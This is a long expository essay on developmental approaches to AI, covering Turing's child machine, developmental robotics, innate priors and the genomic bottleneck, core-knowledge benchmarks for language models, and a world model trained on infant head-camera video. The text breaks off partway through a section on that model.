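# Embodied development, built-in priors and path dependence in artificial minds

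## The idea of raising an artificial mind like a child

In developmental artificial intelligence, the designer starts with a simple learner that has a few built-in assumptions, or priors, and lets it build up its abilities in stages instead of trying to supply adult abilities directly. The learner usually has a physical or simulated body, and it develops partly through its own activity and partly through teaching. Supporters hope that such a machine would pick up common sense along the way, such as knowing that a cup falls when nobody holds it or that a person with full hands may want a door opened. The approach has its own research field, developmental robotics, and some of its ideas have recently reached researchers who train language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots.

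### Turing's child machine

In the last pages of *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing (1950) set out the idea of raising a machine like a child, because he wanted a faster method than writing the whole program by hand. The paper introduced the imitation game, in which a questioner tries to tell a machine from a person by their answers. Turing thought a machine would need no more than about a billion binary digits of storage to play the game well, but he wrote only about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, sixty people would need about fifty years to fill the storage, even if they threw nothing away.

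Turing reasoned that an adult mind comes from its state at birth, its education, and its other experience. A programmer could therefore write the newborn state and leave the rest to teaching. Turing compared a child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and hoped that so little mechanism would be easy to program. He did not expect anyone to get the child machine right at the first attempt. The experimenter would teach one version, see how well it learned, alter it and try again. This process resembles evolution, except that the experimenter could trace a weakness to its cause.

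Turing left open how much to build into the child, which might be as simple as possible or might come with a complete system of logical inference. He was clearer about how to teach it. A builder can make a machine respond to reward and punishment by arranging that whatever happened just before a punishment becomes less likely to happen again, and whatever happened before a reward more likely. But such signals carry little information, roughly one yes or no each, so the teacher also needs another channel, such as a language for giving orders. Turing taught a small child machine a few things this way but did not consider the experiment a real success. He also expected the teacher to know little about what was going on inside the pupil.

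*Embodied AI* (2025), a survey of robots and simulated agents, traces to Turing the idea that intelligence is inherently linked to physical experience. Turing's 1950 paper gives that idea much less support. He described a machine with no legs and possibly no eyes, and thought this need not matter much, since Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, got an education once she and her teacher could communicate in both directions. Keller could touch and move, though, so her case is better evidence against the need for eyes and ears than against the need for a body. Turing did suggest buying a machine the best sense organs available and teaching it English by pointing at things and naming them. He also suggested starting with chess, and recommended trying both approaches.

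### From Piaget to baby robots

Turing wrote almost nothing about how children develop, which was the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget's main subject. Piaget held that children construct their knowledge by acting on the world and pass through four stages in order. In the sensorimotor stage, from birth to about two, infants learn by looking, grasping, mouthing and moving. In the pre-operational stage, to about seven, they use words and images to stand for things. In the third stage they reason logically about concrete objects, and in the fourth, from about eleven, they reason about abstract possibilities. A central achievement of the sensorimotor stage is object permanence, the understanding that a thing still exists when it is out of sight, which Piaget studied in the 1930s with games of peek-a-boo. Psychologists have since argued about how much of this understanding infants have to learn,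 and some argue that infants have core knowledge, a small set of innate early abilities.

Roboticists took up both lines of thought in the 1990s. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Rodney Brooks and others built a humanoid robot called Cog on the hypothesis that human-level intelligence requires long experience with people, as infants have. Work on Cog had stopped by 2003. By then the field had a name, developmental robotics, and a literature. Its first international workshop met in Michigan in April 2000. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of machines that act in the physical world, cites 2001 papers by Weng and colleagues and by Asada and colleagues, and a 2003 review by Lungarella and colleagues. Developmental robotics differed from ordinary robotics in that the engineer did not know in advance which tasks the robot would have to learn. The robot was supposed to keep adding skills,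 each more complex than the last.

Researchers have become more modest about comparing artificial minds with children. *Physical AI* treats infant development as a source of mechanisms, such as a robot's calibration of its own body or the reuse of old skills in new ones, and does not require robots to follow an infant's timetable. Other researchers have instead made their simulated infants more realistic. In *MIMo grows! Simulating body and sensory development in a multimodal infant model*, López, Lenz and colleagues (2025) objected that most robot babies have a body fixed at one age, although newborns and toddlers can do very different things and so have very different experiences. Their simulated infant grows from birth to 24 months. Its muscles strengthen as its limbs get bigger, its eyesight sharpens, and experimenters can delay its nerve signals. It learned to reach for a target even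 with a 200-millisecond delay, but learning took longer and its hand wavered on the way.

### A current proposal

*Bootstrapping Developmental AIs* (Stefik and Price, 2024) combines all the parts in one plan. It opens with a father standing at a closet door with his arms full of parcels. His toddler leaves a tower of blocks, runs over and opens the door. To do that, the child has to see that his father has a plan, that the plan needs a free hand, that freeing a hand would mean dropping the parcels, and that he could help. Two years earlier, the same child could not have told his father from a shadow on the wall. Stefik and Price ask what it would take for a machine to make the same progress.

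They sort abilities, which they call competences, by how an agent comes to have them. Evolution supplies a child's innate competences, and engineers would have to supply a robot's. An agent develops others by acting and seeing what happens, and it gets the rest from other people, through imitation, teaching and reading. A robot has already taken the first steps in this kind of development. In 2019 Jonathan Juett and Benjamin Kuipers gave a robot arm two programmed reflexes modelled on a baby's, one that flailed the arm and one that closed the hand when something touched it. The robot learned to reach for objects, grasp them and move them from the results of these reflex movements, so its body helped produce the experience it learned from.

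From there, the robot would develop much as a child does. It would learn to perceive and handle objects, then to form goals and string actions together, explore out of curiosity, imitate, play with others, and finally communicate and use language, with the stages overlapping as they do in children. People would teach and play with the robots throughout, and Stefik and Price picture robot children splashing at the water tables of a children's museum, perhaps beside human children. They admit that this would be expensive, and they leave open who would do the parenting, how to keep it safe and how it would convey suitable values. To reduce the cost, they propose that engineers copy what one robot has learned into others, which would then need no childhood of their own. The copies would also inherit whatever had gone wrong in the original's upbringing, and Stefik and Price caution that a population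 with diverse training is more robust to security flaws.

Most of this remains a plan. When Stefik and Price wrote, no developmental system had progressed beyond the abilities of a child younger than a toddler. ITALK, one of the most ambitious projects, taught iCub, a robot the size of a two-and-a-half-year-old, names for objects, then words for actions and attributes, then simple grammar. It aimed only at development up to about the age of two. Nobody had taken a robot through the later stages of pointing and gesture, conversation and reading, so the case for those stages rests on how children develop.

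### How engineers train a network today

Most current AI systems are made differently. A neural network is a very large formula with adjustable numbers, often billions of them, called weights or parameters. Engineers usually set the weights to random values initially, so the untrained network produces nonsense. They then train it. *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law* (2023) describes training as a loop of showing the network an example, comparing its output with the desired output, working backwards through the network to find how each weight contributed to the difference, and adjusting the weights to make the right output more likely.

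The loss is the number that measures how wrong the output was. A language model predicts the next token, meaning a word or a piece of one, by giving every possible token a probability. If it gave the token that actually came next a probability p, the loss is −ln p, the negative of the natural logarithm. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.69, a probability of 0.01 a loss of about 4.6, and certainty in the right answer a loss of zero. For each weight, the computer calculates the slope of the loss, that is, how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. It then moves the weight a small step the other way:

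new weight = old weight − (step size × slope)

In practice, each step of gradient descent uses only a small, randomly chosen batch of examples, which is called stochastic gradient descent. Two training runs may start from different random weights or use the same examples in a different order. Path dependence is the extent to which such differences persist in the finished system.

A language model is trained in phases. Pretraining is by far the longest. The model predicts the next token across a huge and varied body of text, and so picks up grammar, facts and a good deal of skill. Midtraining is a shorter, later phase in which developers refine the quality of the data and extend the length of text the model can handle, according to *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (Mo, Shi and colleagues, 2025). The boundaries between phases are loose, and *OctoThinker* (2025) notes that the term "midtraining"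 has no agreed definition and reportedly dates from an OpenAI job description of mid-2024. Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant. Engineers train it on examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning) and then reward the answers that people or other models prefer (reinforcement learning). *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) reports that post-training data is often orders of magnitude smaller than pretraining data.

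Each training phase starts with the weights from the one before, so a finished assistant is a random network altered by pretraining, then midtraining, then post-training. In this limited sense, a language model already has stages of development. But Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) point out in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* that children choose for themselves what to attend to and when to watch or act, while human experts choose a model's data and training recipe, and the model learns essentially nothing once it is in use.

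The amount of text used to train a model is also a poor guide to the least it would have needed. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives a well-known rule of about 20 tokens per parameter for the best use of a fixed training budget, and reports that recent commercial systems use hundreds or thousands. Developers accept the extra training because it makes the finished model cheaper to run.

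### Three claims in one proposal

People who want to raise machines like children tend to give several reasons at once. Stefik and Price offer, as a hypothesis, that machines "require" rich physical and social experience to acquire language. They also suggest that their approach may be a more direct route to machines that get on with people, and they remark that what a learning system does depends on what it learned early as well as late. These are different claims:

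1. The necessity claim: no system will reach general intelligence, the ability to cope with about as wide a range of tasks as a person can, without embodied development.
2. The efficiency claim: a system that develops through a body and in stages needs less data to reach a given level of ability.
3. The shaping claim: the early stages of training settle, or at least strongly constrain, the values and abilities a system ends up with.

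*NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) plainly states half of the necessity claim, that embodiment is necessary for general intelligence, though perhaps not sufficient. Its main argument is that the only agents everyone agrees are intelligent have bodies. This shows that minds can arise in bodies, but not that they can arise only there, and it leaves open whether a childhood is also necessary.

Much smaller experiments can support the efficiency claim. In *Minimal Embodiment Enables Efficient Learning of Number Concepts in Robot* (2026), a robot model that learned to count with a body needed less data than models trained on vision alone, and it mastered small numbers before large ones, as children do. That result might not extend to other subjects, such as chemistry. It also concerns saving data, whereas Turing wanted to save programmers' time and Stefik and Price hope to shorten the research.

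The shaping claim does not require a body. Drechsler and Plump (2026), in *Formal Raising*, trace a line from Turing's child machine to "model raising", a proposal by Aydin and colleagues for language models. Developers now add most of a model's good behaviour in post-training, after the model has acquired its abilities. Aydin and colleagues propose teaching values alongside knowledge from the first token of training. They would do this without physical interaction, using texts rewritten as first-person experience and put in a deliberate order.

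An imaginary example shows how the claims differ. Suppose engineers want a machine that can run any kitchen. They raise some robots from a simple start, with months of play before any cooking, and train other systems on recipes and videos before connecting them to robotic arms.

Suppose the raised robots eventually manage any kitchen, while the systems trained on records never get past following recipes, however much data they get. Suppose also that the raised robots need more data to reach every level both kinds reach, and that robots from very different nurseries end up cooking alike. Then only the necessity claim is true. If instead both kinds master the kitchen, but the raised robots need a hundredth of the data and later training removes every difference between nurseries, only the efficiency claim is true. In a third case, both kinds succeed with the same amount of data, but robots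 rewarded in their first months for speed over care still rush with knives after years of correction, and so do systems whose first videos showed hurried cooks. Then only the shaping claim is true, and it applies even to developers who have never considered building a body.

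## What a learner must start with

Nobody in this debate thinks that a machine that grows up in stages can begin with nothing. People disagree about how much it needs, how specific that has to be, and where it should come from. Nativists hold that minds start with a good deal of structure fitted to particular subjects, such as objects or language, while empiricists hold that they start with general ways of learning and get the rest from experience. Even the empiricist's learner must have a prior, for a mathematical reason.

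### Why some assumption is unavoidable

The no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert published in 1996, concerns a learner that sees the correct labels for some inputs and has to guess the rest. If every possible labelling of the inputs is equally likely to be the true one, then no method of guessing does better than any other on the inputs it has not seen, averaged over all the labellings. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) gives the expected error as (k − 1)/k, where k is the number of possible labels. With two labels the error is one half, the same as tossing a coin.

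A small case shows why. There are eight possible three-bit inputs, from 000 to 111, and 2⁸ = 256 ways to label each of them 0 or 1. Suppose the learner sees that 000, 001, 010 and 011 have the label 0, and that 100 and 101 have the label 1. Four of the 256 labellings fit this data, because 110 and 111 could each still have either label. The table gives the number of correct guesses for these two inputs under three ways of guessing.

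| True labels of 110 and 111 | Guess 1, 1 | Guess 1, 0 | Guess 0, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The one remaining guess, 0 and 1, also averages one out of two.

Two rules fit all six labels. Under the first, the label always matches the first bit, so both of the others should be 1. Under the second, the label is 1 only when the first bit is 1 and the second is 0, so both should be 0. Since the data fit both rules, the choice between them has to come from the learner's inductive bias. Most people will guess 1 for both, which reflects a preference for the shorter rule. Whether that preference helps depends on which rule the world follows. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the first-bit rule is true, and that otherwise the four possible labellings of the remaining two are equally likely. Guessing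 1 and 1 then gets 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.9 right on average. In a world that follows the longer rule, the same guess gets both wrong.

Mathematicians measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program, in some fixed programming language, that outputs the data. Fewer than one in a thousand strings of bits has a program more than ten bits shorter than the string itself, because there are too few short programs. So when the No Free Lunch theorem treats all labellings as equally likely, almost all the worlds it averages over are noise. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023) concludes that a preference for simple labellings is enough to learn from simple data, whatever the data are about. A learner therefore needs some prior, but the theorem gives no reason to think it needs one about objects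 or people.

A nativist can still argue that the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. A translator of fixed length can turn programs in one language into programs in another, so the choice of language hardly matters when there is plenty of data. When there is little, the translator's length can decide which rule looks simplest. "The ball is still behind the sofa" is a short statement in a language that already has a word for a solid object, and a very long one in a language of coloured dots. Innate knowledge of objects would therefore help most when a learner has little experience, which makes it more relevant to the efficiency claim than to the necessity claim.

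### Where a prior can sit

One place a designer can build an assumption into a learner is its architecture, the pattern of connections between a network's units. A convolutional network applies the same small filter at every position in an image, so whatever it learns about cats in one corner holds in the others. *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains* (Zador, 2019) compares this to the constraints that evolution builds into animals, and calls it one of the major advances of modern AI.

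The training objective also builds in assumptions. A network that has to predict every pixel of the next video frame must devote much of its capacity to details such as leaves and ripples, while a network that only has to predict where the objects will be can ignore them. The learning rule, which determines how the weights change after an error, is another choice. Daniel Grimmer, in *Evolutionary Meta-Learning in Neural Networks as a Neutral Testing Ground for Nativism and Empiricism*, points out that engineers normally pick this rule by hand, along with the scheme for setting the random starting weights. He concludes that the usual way of training networks assumes empiricism without testing it against nativism.

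Innate content is a skill or belief that is present before any data arrive, which is what most people mean by inborn knowledge. Zador's best example is burrowing in deer mice. Closely related species dig burrows of different lengths and layouts, and pups raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents.

Finally, a prior can be built into the reward, which shapes what the learner finds worth doing or attending to. An essay in the magazine Asterisk argues that AI researchers have largely mastered architectures and learning rules but barely explored training signals. It suggests that evolution may have done much of its work on these signals, including the drives behind human social life.

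A learner can use a simple starting cue to acquire concepts it did not start with. Asterisk describes a 2012 computer model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman that was built around one such cue, the moment when one thing makes another move. The model had no built-in concept of a hand, but it labelled whatever caused the movement as a likely hand. Once it could recognize hands, and with an innate face detector to draw its attention to the eyes, it could learn the direction of gaze by assuming that eyes tend to look towards hands. Such learning makes it harder to infer from a child's early abilities what the child had at birth.

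### What infants seem to know

The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke and her colleagues argue that infants have core knowledge, a set of rudimentary expectations about objects, agents, number and space. In their account, infants expect objects to hold together, to keep existing when hidden and not to pass through one another.

The evidence comes mostly from how long babies look at things. In 1985 Renée Baillargeon, Spelke and Stanley Wasserman showed five-month-olds a screen that swung back and forth through half a circle, like a drawbridge, until the babies lost interest. The researchers then placed a box in the screen's path, where the rising screen would hide it. In one test the screen stopped when it reached the box, and in another it swung all the way over, through the space the hidden box should have filled. The babies looked longer at the full swing, even though they had just lost interest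 in that movement. With no box in the way, they showed no such preference.

*A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* (2026), a set of tests for video models, says this experiment shows that infants already expect hidden objects to persist and solid ones not to pass through each other. But in 1999 Susan Rivera, Ann Wakeley and Jonas Langer repeated the experiment without first showing babies the full swing until they got bored. The babies looked longer at the full swing whether or not there was a box, and the researchers concluded that babies simply prefer more movement. Such a preference would explain their result better than it explains the original control. Still, their study shows the weakness of the method, because babies may look longer for many reasons other than a broken expectation.

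Even if the babies did expect the box to be there, they could have learned to in their first five months. *Training Object Permanence in World Models* (2026) notes that Piaget thought object permanence developed gradually through action. A five-month-old has already done some grasping. Luo, Li and Deng (2025), in *The Philosophical Foundations of Growing AI Like a Child*, rely heavily on core knowledge but accept that what looks innate could merely emerge early.

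Testing younger babies leaves less time for learning to explain the results. SciTechDaily's *New Brain Scans Reveal Hidden Intelligence in Babies* (2026) reports on a study that enrolled 130 two-month-olds and scanned their brains while they looked at pictures from 12 categories, such as cats, trees and shopping carts. The patterns of activity already differed by category, but babies have seen a lot by two months, so learning could still explain the difference. Studies that control what an animal has experienced give stronger evidence, but most would be unethical to do with children. Zador cites monkeys that were raised without seeing any faces and preferred faces the first time they saw them.

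### How much a genome can hold

Anything innate has to reach the brain through the genes, so Zador uses the size of the genome to limit how much can be innate. The human genome has about 3 × 10⁹ nucleotides. Each is one of four chemical letters, worth two bits, so the genome holds about 6 × 10⁹ bits, a little under a gigabyte. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with at least 10³ connections each, or 10¹⁴ in all. Specifying which of the 10¹¹ neurons a connection leads to takes log₂(10¹¹) ≈ 37 bits. A full list of connections would therefore need 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. *Lost in translation* makes the same comparison but counts only one bit per connection, and the genome is still too small by a factor of about 17,000.

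The genome of the worm *C. elegans* is large enough to hold a complete list of the connections between its neurons. The worm has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, so the list takes only about 58,000 bits, or seven kilobytes. Within an inbred strain, the wiring is largely the same from one worm to the next.

Zador argues that in larger brains the genome must carry rules for growing connections instead of a list of them, a constraint he calls the genomic bottleneck. A short rule such as "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" can lay out a grid of any size. The genome cannot encode a large amount of arbitrary detail, such as the faces of particular people or the vocabulary of a language, but it can encode a tendency to notice faces. Rats, similarly, have an innate readiness to map spaces but must learn each map. When pups first explore beyond the nest, cells in their brains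 begin to map the space, with each cell active in its own spot.

The arithmetic does not settle how much is innate. The genome could specify the rest of the body and still have ample room for Spelke's short list of principles. Zador argues from behaviour that much is innate, since a colt walks within hours of birth and spiders are ready to hunt as soon as they hatch. He also suspects that the narrow bottleneck is useful, because rules that have to be short are more likely to be general. The marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times as large as ours, so biology did not require ours to be the size it is.

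Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, used artificial networks to test whether a small genome can carry a good deal of ability. They compressed the weights of trained networks by several orders of magnitude and used the compressed description, which stood in for the genome, to set up new networks. Some of these performed nearly as well before any training as the originals had after it. On harder problems, the compression also helped the networks learn new tasks.

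### The case that language models lack foundations

Luo, Li and Deng turn the psychology of infants into an argument about language models. It begins with two puzzles. Models that solve hard problems can fail when someone changes a small detail, and they can fail at things that any child finds easy. The roboticist Hans Moravec noticed the second pattern in machines decades ago, and it has become known as Moravec's paradox. The argument that both puzzles have one cause goes roughly as follows:

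1. In people, complex abilities grow out of simpler ones in the same area. A child learns that spreading out a row of coins does not add any coins, and later arithmetic builds on that.
2. The simplest of these abilities are core knowledge, which appears too early in life to have come from language.
3. Language models learn from text that mixes the simple and the abstract from the start. They do not acquire the simple abilities, and making the models bigger does not help.
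4. Minds and models develop in a similar enough way that missing foundations do similar damage in both.
5. So models are brittle because they lack core knowledge.

Much of the argument depends on the fourth premise, which has the least support and rests on an analogy. Piaget and the philosopher Jerry Fodor both thought that children advance through general growth in their power to represent things, and a larger network also has more of that power. Luo and colleagues admit that the premise may fail if intelligence is multiply realizable, that is, if quite different mechanisms can produce it. A model might then learn arithmetic without first learning about coins.

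The researchers consider three reasons why models might lack core knowledge. The models may have no innate mechanism for it. They may have learned it but be unable to access it, because examples of basic facts, such as that an object keeps its size, are scattered throughout the training data, whereas facts about a particular battle appear close together. Or they may have been trained on everything at once instead of starting with simple material. The researchers conclude that none of these reasons makes the current architecture incapable of acquiring core knowledge, and that models may not need any innate structure if they get the right data.

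Their remedy is to turn developmental psychology experiments into training material. In Piaget's three-mountains task, a child looks at a model landscape from every side, then picks the photograph that shows what a doll sees from its own position. A physics simulator could produce endless variations with different landscapes, dolls and questions. *Training Object Permanence in World Models*, published in September 2026, describes such a training set for object permanence and solidity. This should allow a better test of the argument, in which researchers train two otherwise identical models, one with such material and one without, and see whether the first is less brittle at unrelated tasks. Better performance on the training puzzles would not be enough, since any model improves at what it practises.

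### How models score on children's tasks

The third premise rests on a benchmark from an overlapping group of researchers. Li, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models*, wrote 1,503 multiple-choice questions about images and videos, covering 12 abilities that children acquire at different ages. For object permanence, a video might show someone hiding a ball under one of several cups and shuffling them. The researchers tested 230 models, each with 11 different prompts, and compared them with people recruited online. These are some of the scores, as percentages:

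| Ability | People | GPT-4o | o1 | QVQ-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing where objects begin and end | 85.7 | 87.2 | 78.8 | 82.6 |
| Object permanence | 88.1 | 52.9 | 57.0 | 53.2 |
| Intuitive physics | 91.5 | 58.8 | 75.5 | 59.1 |
| Taking another's viewpoint | 92.0 | 43.1 | 55.2 | 83.3 |
| Understanding intentions | 82.0 | 85.2 | 87.5 | 30.7 |
| Using tools | 91.9 | 96.9 | 98.2 | 94.8 |
| All twelve abilities | 87.0 | 69.3 | 74.9 | 68.1 |

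The upside-down development that Luo and colleagues describe is a tendency with large exceptions. The two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, broadly fit it. They matched or beat people on intentions and tools, which children master late, and fell far behind on object permanence and viewpoints. But GPT-4o was also as good as people at finding the edges of objects, one of the earliest abilities on the list. QVQ-72B, an open model from Alibaba, had nearly the opposite profile on viewpoints and intentions, and several other open models resembled it.

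Li and colleagues also found that increasing model size improved performance less on seven of the nine earlier abilities than on the later ones, and made models worse at taking another's viewpoint. Models trained to reason at length did no better overall than their ordinary counterparts. But adding a short explanation of the concept to the prompt raised accuracy by more than 6%, which suggests that the models had some of the knowledge but couldn't easily access it.

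A further experiment, called concept hacking, tested whether right answers came from understanding. The researchers altered the pictures for 45 questions so that each question had the opposite answer. For instance, a bridge that only seems to narrow with distance could become one that really does narrow. People did about equally well on both versions, but almost no model did. GPT-4o and some other models did well on the originals but worse than chance on the altered ones, as one would expect if they had learned what such pictures usually show.

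Across models, scores on permanence, continuity and space correlated only weakly with scores on most of the later abilities, which fits the larger argument less well. Li and colleagues take this to mean that the models lack proper foundations, but it could equally mean that a machine does not need those foundations for the later abilities. They also found that most of the 12 abilities predicted how well a model did on public benchmarks. Because better models tend to be better at many things, this correlation cannot show which ability supports which.

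Later tests found similar gaps. *IntPhys 2* (2025) copies the method used with infants, showing video models possible and impossible events that involve permanence, continuity and solidity. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) explains that a measure of the model's surprise replaces looking time, because the impossible video should depart further from the model's predictions. The models of mid-2025 had serious trouble with *IntPhys 2*.

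*BabyVision* (2026) tests early visual skills with 388 questions that depend as little as possible on language. Adults scored 94.1%, and the best model in January 2026 scored 49.7%. On a smaller version that children also took, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored slightly above the average three-year-old and about 20 points below six-year-olds, while most other leading models scored below the three-year-olds (The Decoder, *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily*). A suspected cause is what The Decoder calls a "verbalization bottleneck", in which the models turn a picture into something like words before they reason about it and lose whatever is hard to put into words.

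Scores rose later in 2026, largely when models could use tools. *Kimi K2.6*, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 39.8% on *BabyVision* unaided and 68.5% when it could write and run its own programs, according to its model card. The highest scores in the card's comparison were 51.6% unaided and 80.2% with programs. Programs can enlarge part of a picture or measure it, and toddlers don't solve the tasks that way. The higher scores therefore don't establish whether the models gained the missing perception, but they are evidence against the idea that models must perceive as a child does to get the answers. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the scores are weak evidence about what scaling can never achieve.

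### The Bitter Lesson and learned priors

If models do lack something basic, researchers could try to build it in, but the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued against this in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". He concluded from decades of AI research that general methods which improve with more computing power, chiefly search and learning, had repeatedly overtaken systems built on people's own understanding. In advice that Luo and colleagues quote, he told researchers to stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects or other agents, because the world's complexity is endless, and to "build in only the meta-methods" that can discover it.

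Sutton argues from scaling's track record, but Luo and colleagues object that past success is a poor reason to expect scaling to fix every remaining weakness when nobody can explain how it worked. Convolutional networks, which have a built-in assumption about position, also make it harder to argue that nothing specific should be built in. Still, Sutton's advice is compatible with the no-free-lunch theorem, since a general method can prefer simple explanations without assuming anything about objects. It is also largely compatible with Luo and colleagues' proposal to change the data and leave the architecture alone, although people would still decide which of a child's abilities the data should teach.

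Grimmer goes further and argues that nativists can accept the Bitter Lesson. In his reading, it warns against innate structure that people write by hand, and leaves room for innate structure that a machine finds by search. Meta-learning, or learning to learn, is one way to do this. An inner loop trains a network as usual, like a single lifetime. An outer loop then resets the network, adjusts its starting weights or its learning rule, and runs the training again, like a new generation. In the version Grimmer favours, the outer loop tries to maximize

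M(θ₀, A) = Σₙ L(θₙ)

where θ₀ is the set of starting weights, A is the learning rule, and L(θₙ) is how well the network performs after n steps of training. The sum covers the whole of training, so early performance counts as much as late. Suppose one starting state leads to scores of 2, 6 and 10, and another to 8, 9 and 10. Both end at 10, but their totals are 18 and 27, and the outer loop prefers the second.

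Grimmer derives the same formula from a simple model of childhood in which every failure carries some risk of death. L is then the logarithm of the chance of surviving each moment, and the sum is the logarithm of the chance of surviving all of them. Zador makes the same point without mathematics, arguing that if two species are equally capable as adults, the one whose young need less learning will outcompete the other. Learning is more useful when the surroundings change too fast for inherited habits to remain suitable. How much becomes innate therefore depends on the environment, since neither nativism nor empiricism is built into the procedure.

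If priors can be learned in this way, a child's data is harder to compare with a model's. Researchers often compare the roughly 100 million words from which a child learns a language with the trillions of tokens in a training run. Grimmer also counts the experience of the child's ancestors. An unbroken line of parents and children hearing 20,000 words a day would have heard about 730 billion words over 100,000 years, more than the 300 billion tokens used to train GPT-3 in 2020.

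The total is suggestive, but evolution used those words much less efficiently than training does. Training adjusts a network's weights after every small batch of text, whereas evolution's feedback came mainly through who survived and had children, over roughly 4,000 generations. Whatever was gained also had to fit into the genome.

Pretraining is a more familiar way to learn a prior. By the time engineers begin post-training, the model already has strong expectations about language and the world, so it can learn a new task from few examples. Zador suggests that we might as well call the training of a network "supervised evolution", since it has to do the work of both evolution and a lifetime's learning. But an animal inherits only what its genes can carry, while the next phase of training inherits all of the network's weights, including any quirks learned from earlier data. Turing's plan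 to improve his child machine from one version to the next was also an outer loop.

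## What can be learned by watching a child's world

Researchers can test how much common sense a learner with few priors could get from a child's surroundings, because families have let them record a good deal of what children see and hear. The BabyView dataset contains video from small cameras worn on children's heads. Its 2025 release has 868 hours from 34 children, mostly filmed at home between the ages of five months and three years, with about 100 hours from older children at a preschool. At ten waking hours a day, that is about three months of experience. A network trained on these recordings can't choose where to look or reach for anything, so the experiments leave out whatever active exploration adds.

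### Predicting the second frame

*Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (Aw, Kotar and colleagues, 2026) describes the Zero-shot World Model (ZWM), a network trained on BabyView. "Zero-shot" means that the network performs a task without being trained on it or shown examples of it. During training, the network learns only to predict one video frame from another.

The two frames are between 0.15 and 0.45 seconds apart, and the computer divides each into 1,024 square patches. The network receives all of the first frame and a random 10% of the second, about 102 patches, and predicts the rest. The loss is the average squared difference between the predicted pixels and the real ones.

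A tenth of the patches are too few to show what a mug or sofa looks like, so the network has to get that from the first frame. But those patches show where things have moved. If one shows part of the mug's handle slightly to the left of where it was, the rest of the mug has probably moved left too. To predict well, the network must learn which parts of a scene move together. Aw and colleagues checked how much the visible patches convey by scoring predictions only on patches they never revealed. Revealing 1% of the second frame removed 65% of the error, and revealing 10% removed about 90%.

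After training, the researchers get answers from the network by changing its input slightly and comparing the new prediction with the old one. To find out where a point went, they paint a small white dot on it in the first frame and run the network again with the same visible patches. The two predictions differ most where the dot ended up. If the dot was 100 pixels from the left edge and the largest difference is at 112, the point moved 12 pixels to the right. Such measurements across an image are called optical flow.

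The same method gives depth when applied to two pictures taken at the same moment by side-by-side cameras, which stand in for a pair of eyes. A near point shifts more between the two pictures than a distant one, so a point that shifts by 12 pixels is closer than one that shifts by 4.

To find an object, such as a mug, the researchers move one patch of it to a different place in the second frame. They also keep the corners of the picture fixed, because otherwise the change could look like camera movement. The network predicts a scene in which the rest of the mug has moved with the patch, and the researchers count everything that moved as one object. For physical events, they show the network where a person's hand has gone, again with some fixed background, and it predicts what happened to the things on the table.

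### How ZWM compares with trained specialists

The table compares ZWM with the best supervised system on each test. A supervised system learns from correct answers supplied by people or a simulator. The motion score is the share of points placed within a set distance of the correct position, averaged over five distances from 1 to 16 pixels. The object score is the area inside both the predicted and true outlines divided by the area inside either, so a perfect outline scores 1.

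| System | Motion | Depth | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZWM, infant video, 170 million parameters | 61.6% | 94.2% | 0.496 |
| ZWM, infant video, 1 billion parameters | 65.0% | 89.3% | 0.500 |
| ZWM, 7,000 hours of varied video, 1 billion parameters | 74.0% | 96.1% | 0.610 |
| Best supervised system | 62.5% | 100% | 0.622 |

These are strong results for a network trained without labels on only three months' worth of video, but some of the comparisons favor ZWM. In the motion test every system got just two frames, which suits ZWM. CoTracker3, a supervised system built to follow points through a whole video, scored 58.0% with two frames and 74.5% with the full video. ZWM also beat GPT-4o on depth by almost 30 points and people by about 10, but GPT-4o and the people had to judge from a single picture. The depth test also had only 103 questions, and the gap between the two infant-trained networks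 was five questions.

The physics test used 100 pairs of pictures in which a hand moves something on a table. It covered whether an object moves in one piece, what happens to an object when its support moves or goes away, and whether pushing one object moves another. A prediction counted as correct if it was closer to what happened than to the starting picture, which is a generous standard because a prediction can pass while getting the movement only roughly right. The infant-trained networks got between 94% and 99% of predictions correct, depending on network size and the measure of closeness. On a finer scale, where 1 is a perfect prediction of the motion and 0 means predicting no change, the larger network scored 0.93 for objects moving in one piece but 0.74 and 0.79 for the two kinds of support.

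Aw and colleagues then trained ZWM on 132 hours of recordings from one child, made between 9 and 30 months of age. It did about as well on most tasks as the version trained on all 34 children. One child's habits in one home apparently provide enough variety for a network to learn how things move, how they look from two angles and how they hold together.

None of the tests covered object permanence. In training, ZWM takes in two frames less than half a second apart, so it has no memory of a ball that rolled behind the sofa five seconds ago. Aw and colleagues left the ability out deliberately, arguing that the usual tests mostly measure working memory and that a failure would be little evidence about a model's grasp of physics. That is a fair reason for a test designer, but the results therefore provide no evidence about object permanence, which is central to the argument about core knowledge.

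### What the designers supplied

ZWM depends heavily on which patches it is shown. The researchers used the same infant video to train two variants that hid equal amounts of both frames.

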